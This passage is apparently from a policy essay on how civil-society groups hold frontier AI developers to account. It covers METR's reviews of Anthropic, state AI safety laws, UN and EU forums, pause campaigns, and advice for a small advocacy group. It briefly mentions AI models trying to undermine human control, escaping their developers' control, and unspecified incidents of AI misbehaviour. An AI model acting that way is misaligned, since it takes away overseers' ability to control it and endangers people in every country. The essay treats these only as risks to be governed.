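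The first results appeared on November 5. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the July models had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up research at the company. According to the study, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative.

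METR published its October review in full, although Anthropic could have vetoed it. Anthropic had no veto over the November review, but much of the evidence was redacted because METR had seen far more that the company wanted to keep from competitors. METR had also won the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the review's findings depended on the redacted material, so readers know which findings they have to take on trust.

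It is hard to say how much of this METR achieved by cooperating. Anthropic announced the new access before the October criticism was public, though it had already read the draft. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had pledged to let in outside evaluators, and the company had signed a White House accord in which AI developers promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Those promises meant Anthropic needed an evaluator that people would believe, and few exist. That probably helped METR get better terms more than a year of polite reviews did. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, so METR may become easier to replace.

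Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties couldn't audit a client. METR also has too few people, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Amodei compared the evaluators to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors have legal authority. METR's published criticisms suggest that the social ties matter less than Gyges fears, but the objection about withdrawing access is harder to answer. According to the AI commentator Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, even Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its mission, had not requested an outside review of the August report, though it could have.

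In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that an evaluator's verdict rests largely on judgment that others can't inspect, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Cotra thinks outside evaluators can do valuable work but gives priority to publishing the evidence. A group can demand publication without holding a seat on any governance body.

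### What the state laws added

California lets outside organizations formally sponsor bills, and AI safety groups have done this twice. The first bill, SB 1047, would have made developers of the largest models liable for some catastrophic harms and required outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after heavy industry opposition, then asked a group of academics for advice. The youth-led advocacy group Encode and two other organizations sponsored a narrower successor, SB 53, which followed the academics' emphasis on transparency. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

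Under SB 53, large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The bill no longer contained the liability rules, and legislators removed a later requirement for outside audits before the final vote. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as later saying that Anthropic argued for a stronger bill than the one that passed.

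New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was also weakened before it became law. The legislature passed a version that barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offenders. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois then restored an audit requirement that California had given up. Its law, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

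The sponsors gave up their strongest terms in return for binding rules, which no voluntary panel had produced. The work could also be unpleasant. While SB 53 was before the legislature, OpenAI subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, for his private messages about the bill as part of its litigation with Musk. A sheriff's deputy delivered the subpoena to Calvin's home. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics, while Calvin called the subpoena intimidation.

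Congress could still undo all three laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed freeze on state AI regulation, after child-safety groups, state attorneys general and Republican governors had campaigned against it. In October 2026 a draft federal bill written by Anthropic leaked. It would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz doubted it was better than passing nothing, though he thought parts of it were strong. Anthropic had helped pass SB 53, and was therefore prepared to see Congress replace some of it a year later. Groups that work with a company on one bill can't assume it will support them on the next.

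### Seats with little attached

In international forums the more common problem is getting in. On April 16, 2026, digital rights groups wrote to the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who were chairing the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Their letter, *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked for a civil-society liaison to the chairs, at least half of the speaking time for people outside government, background papers seven working days in advance, and a published account of how the chairs had dealt with each contribution. One copy of the letter lists 32 organizations. CADE's *Civil society groups call for stronger participation in UN AI governance dialogue* counts more than 40, so others probably signed later.

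In July, 37 organizations and 11 individuals complained to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. As far as they could tell, the AI for Good Global Commission it had created had hardly any members from civil society or universities. *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* asked for seats and for an explanation of how the commission related to the UN's other AI bodies. It also thanked the chairs of the Global Dialogue for including civil society. At least eight organizations had signed both this letter and the April one, so the thanks may be a sign that the April requests had some effect. The thanks may also have been tact, since the signatories were asking another part of the UN for seats.

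The groups ended both letters by saying they were ready to contribute, and they never threatened to stay away. A threat would have been useless at the ITU, where they had no seats to give up. The Global Dialogue needed them to attend to fulfil its resolution, so they might have pressed harder there. But its main product is a summary by the chairs, so even full participation would have given them influence only over a nonbinding document.

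The European Union's AI Act gives outside groups a stronger legal basis for taking part, because it requires an Advisory Forum of companies, civil society and academics to advise the European Commission and the board of national regulators. Applications closed in September 2025. Seven months later the Commission had named no members and held no meeting, and 30 organizations signed Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*. They pointed out that officials had already finished some of the work of implementing the Act. Discussions of which systems to prohibit or treat as high-risk were mostly taking place between the Commission's AI Office and the board, an arrangement that favored groups with contacts in Brussels.

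In Collingridge's terms, the forum's members will arrive after some of the choices have become hard to reverse. The groups also needed dates because they were short of money and couldn't reserve staff time for a body that might not meet for months.

### Pause and ban campaigns

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The letter urged governments to impose a pause if developers wouldn't agree to one. More than 30,000 people signed it. No leading developer paused, and Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched a competing AI company, xAI, that year.

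Most people who signed the pause letter had nothing to withhold from AI companies. Google's employees in 2018 could leave for other jobs, but a signature from a philosopher or a retired engineer gave OpenAI no reason to change its plans. The letter drew a great deal of attention. Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But ChatGPT's sudden popularity had already made AI a political subject, so nobody can say how much of this the letter caused.

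Later campaigns asked for more. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it. More than 100,000 people signed it. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw such systems and others with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). It hasn't passed, and Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress.

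Cotra writes that by the time of the bill, OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing one stage of training to improve safety after a series of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved, and that several researchers and executives had come to favor slower development overall. She attributes their change of mind to the incidents and the speed of recent progress. The campaigners may have made the idea easier to voice, but they had asked for a slowdown for three years without any such result. The companies can also speed up again whenever they like.

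These campaigners lose little by refusing to sit on company panels, because a group that wants nobody to build superintelligence has no use for a say in how to build it carefully. They can also negotiate elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute supported SB 1047 and lobbied for the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose models, both before and after its pause letter.

### The argument over working with the companies

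People who share these fears disagree sharply about whether to help the companies. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, then built a competitor. Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top," in which a careful company shows that safeguards are practical and puts pressure on rivals to match them. He argues that this works much better if the careful company is among the leaders.

In October 2026 Calvin published a list of Anthropic's actions that he thought contradicted this, and Amodei replied at length in an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces. Calvin's examples included very large deals for computing power, the leaked bill and a new version of the company's safety policy that dropped its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. Amodei called some of these ordinary business, accepted that the company could have handled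 others better and defended the policy change as necessary flexibility. He also listed decisions that had required sacrifices, including support for SB 53, strict biological safeguards and the dispute with the Pentagon.

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and posts as So8res, addresses the underlying claim that others will build the technology anyway. He isn't sure whether it is right to build something so dangerous because one might do it more safely. But he is confident that anyone who makes this argument has an even greater duty to change the conditions that seem to force them to build it, and he doesn't think Anthropic has done so.

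The two sides disagree about what would happen if Anthropic weren't there. Its presence makes the race safer if rivals copy its safeguards, but faster if they mostly copy its models and spend more to keep up. Neither effect can be observed directly. SB 53 is some evidence for Amodei's view, and the leaked bill is some evidence against it.

A civil-society group can work with Anthropic without settling this, but the company may count its participation as support for the strategy. Calvin got a long public answer from the chief executive without having a seat. Few critics could expect such an answer, and he probably got it because Encode had helped pass a law that applied to the company.

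### Where the older disputes are a poor guide

Frontier AI changes faster than any of the machines in the earlier disputes. Printers had about ten years to adjust to the linotype. METR's judgments on Anthropic's July 2026 models came out in October and November. Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether models can automate research are also no longer informative because the models score too well, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. A panel that meets twice a year will often be discussing a model that the company has already replaced.

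Secrecy is also a bigger problem in frontier AI than in the earlier cases. Barnett could count linotypes, and a Nottinghamshire knitter knew which hosier owned which frame, but outsiders can't see a model that a company uses only internally. Even the one group with staff inside Anthropic had to leave out most of its best evidence.

Frontier AI has so few developers that they could be easier to influence. British campaigners against GM food needed to persuade only a handful of supermarket chains, and the state AI laws need to cover only a handful of companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how the small evaluator studied risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single month. The study did not include Chinese developers, and American state laws and public opinion have little influence on them.

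The biggest difference with frontier AI is that some of its harms cross borders. San Francisco's ban on police use of facial recognition protected people there from their own police, whatever other cities did. If a frontier model helped someone make a biological weapon, or escaped its developers' control, a country that had refused the technology would suffer too. People who fear such outcomes gain almost nothing from limits on where companies can use AI. They have to influence whether anyone builds it, or the terms on which everyone does. The closest precedent is Austria's dispute with the Czech Republic over the Temelín nuclear plant, in which Austria got terms because the Czechs needed its vote to join the EU.

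The older cases apply fairly well to concerns about hiring software, school surveillance or chatbots that harm children. A union contract or a city rule can protect the people it covers even if nobody else adopts one.

### Two invitations

Suppose an AI company invites a digital rights group with six staff to join a voluntary safety panel that meets four times a year under a confidentiality agreement. The same week, the European Commission offers the group a place on the AI Act's Advisory Forum.

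The first question for a group invited to join an AI company's panel is whether the panel's recommendations will bind anyone. The company can ignore the panel. But SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published safety framework, so California's attorney general can enforce a recommendation that the company writes into the framework. The company could later remove it, but would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. The group could therefore ask for written answers to each recommendation and a commitment to put the accepted ones in the framework. A company that refuses both probably wants to list the group's name, not act on its advice.

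The Commission can also ignore the forum, which mostly gives opinions when asked. But the forum advises on a binding law, and the Commission must consult it before asking Europe's standards bodies for technical standards. The Commission sent its main request in 2023, before the Act passed, so the group should find out which standards and guidelines are still open.

A group also has to judge whether the convener needs it in particular. It could ask the company who else was invited and what the company would do if everyone declined. It should also ask for an example of a decision that an earlier panel changed. Access Now left the Partnership on AI partly because it had seen no such change. The Commission has a legal duty to appoint a balanced forum, so it needs civil society in general, but it chooses the members and managed without any for at least seven months. A group that represents people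 nobody else does, such as disabled claimants whose benefits depend on an algorithm, is harder to replace than a fourth general privacy organization.

The group should next ask whether it can publish its disagreement. METR's terms with Anthropic are a reasonable minimum for a company panel. The group should be free to publish its conclusions without a veto, and to say when the company has removed something and whether it matters. It should also avoid taking the company's money, though an organization of six people can't easily spare the time unpaid. The Advisory Forum must publish an annual report, so the group could ask whether dissenting members can add their own statements to it.

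Finally, the group should decide what would make it leave and where it would go. It is best to put this in writing before the first meeting, because the group can always find reasons later to stay a little longer. For the company panel, sensible triggers would be the company releasing a model before finishing tests it had promised, or failing to answer a second recommendation. The group could then go to a legislator, a regulator or a journalist, but only if the confidentiality agreement allows it. SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees and wouldn't cover an outside panelist.

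Leaving the forum would be a bigger decision, since the Commission could give the group's place to someone friendlier for the rest of the term. But the group would lose less than it might expect, because anyone can complain to a national regulator about a suspected violation of the AI Act, and the European Parliament will hear from groups that aren't on the forum.

A group of six probably can't do both jobs well. Given these answers, it should take the forum seat, provided some of the drafts it cares about are still open. It can send the company its recommendations in a public letter, which takes a few days' work and needs no confidentiality agreement. If the company wants more, the group can offer METR's terms.
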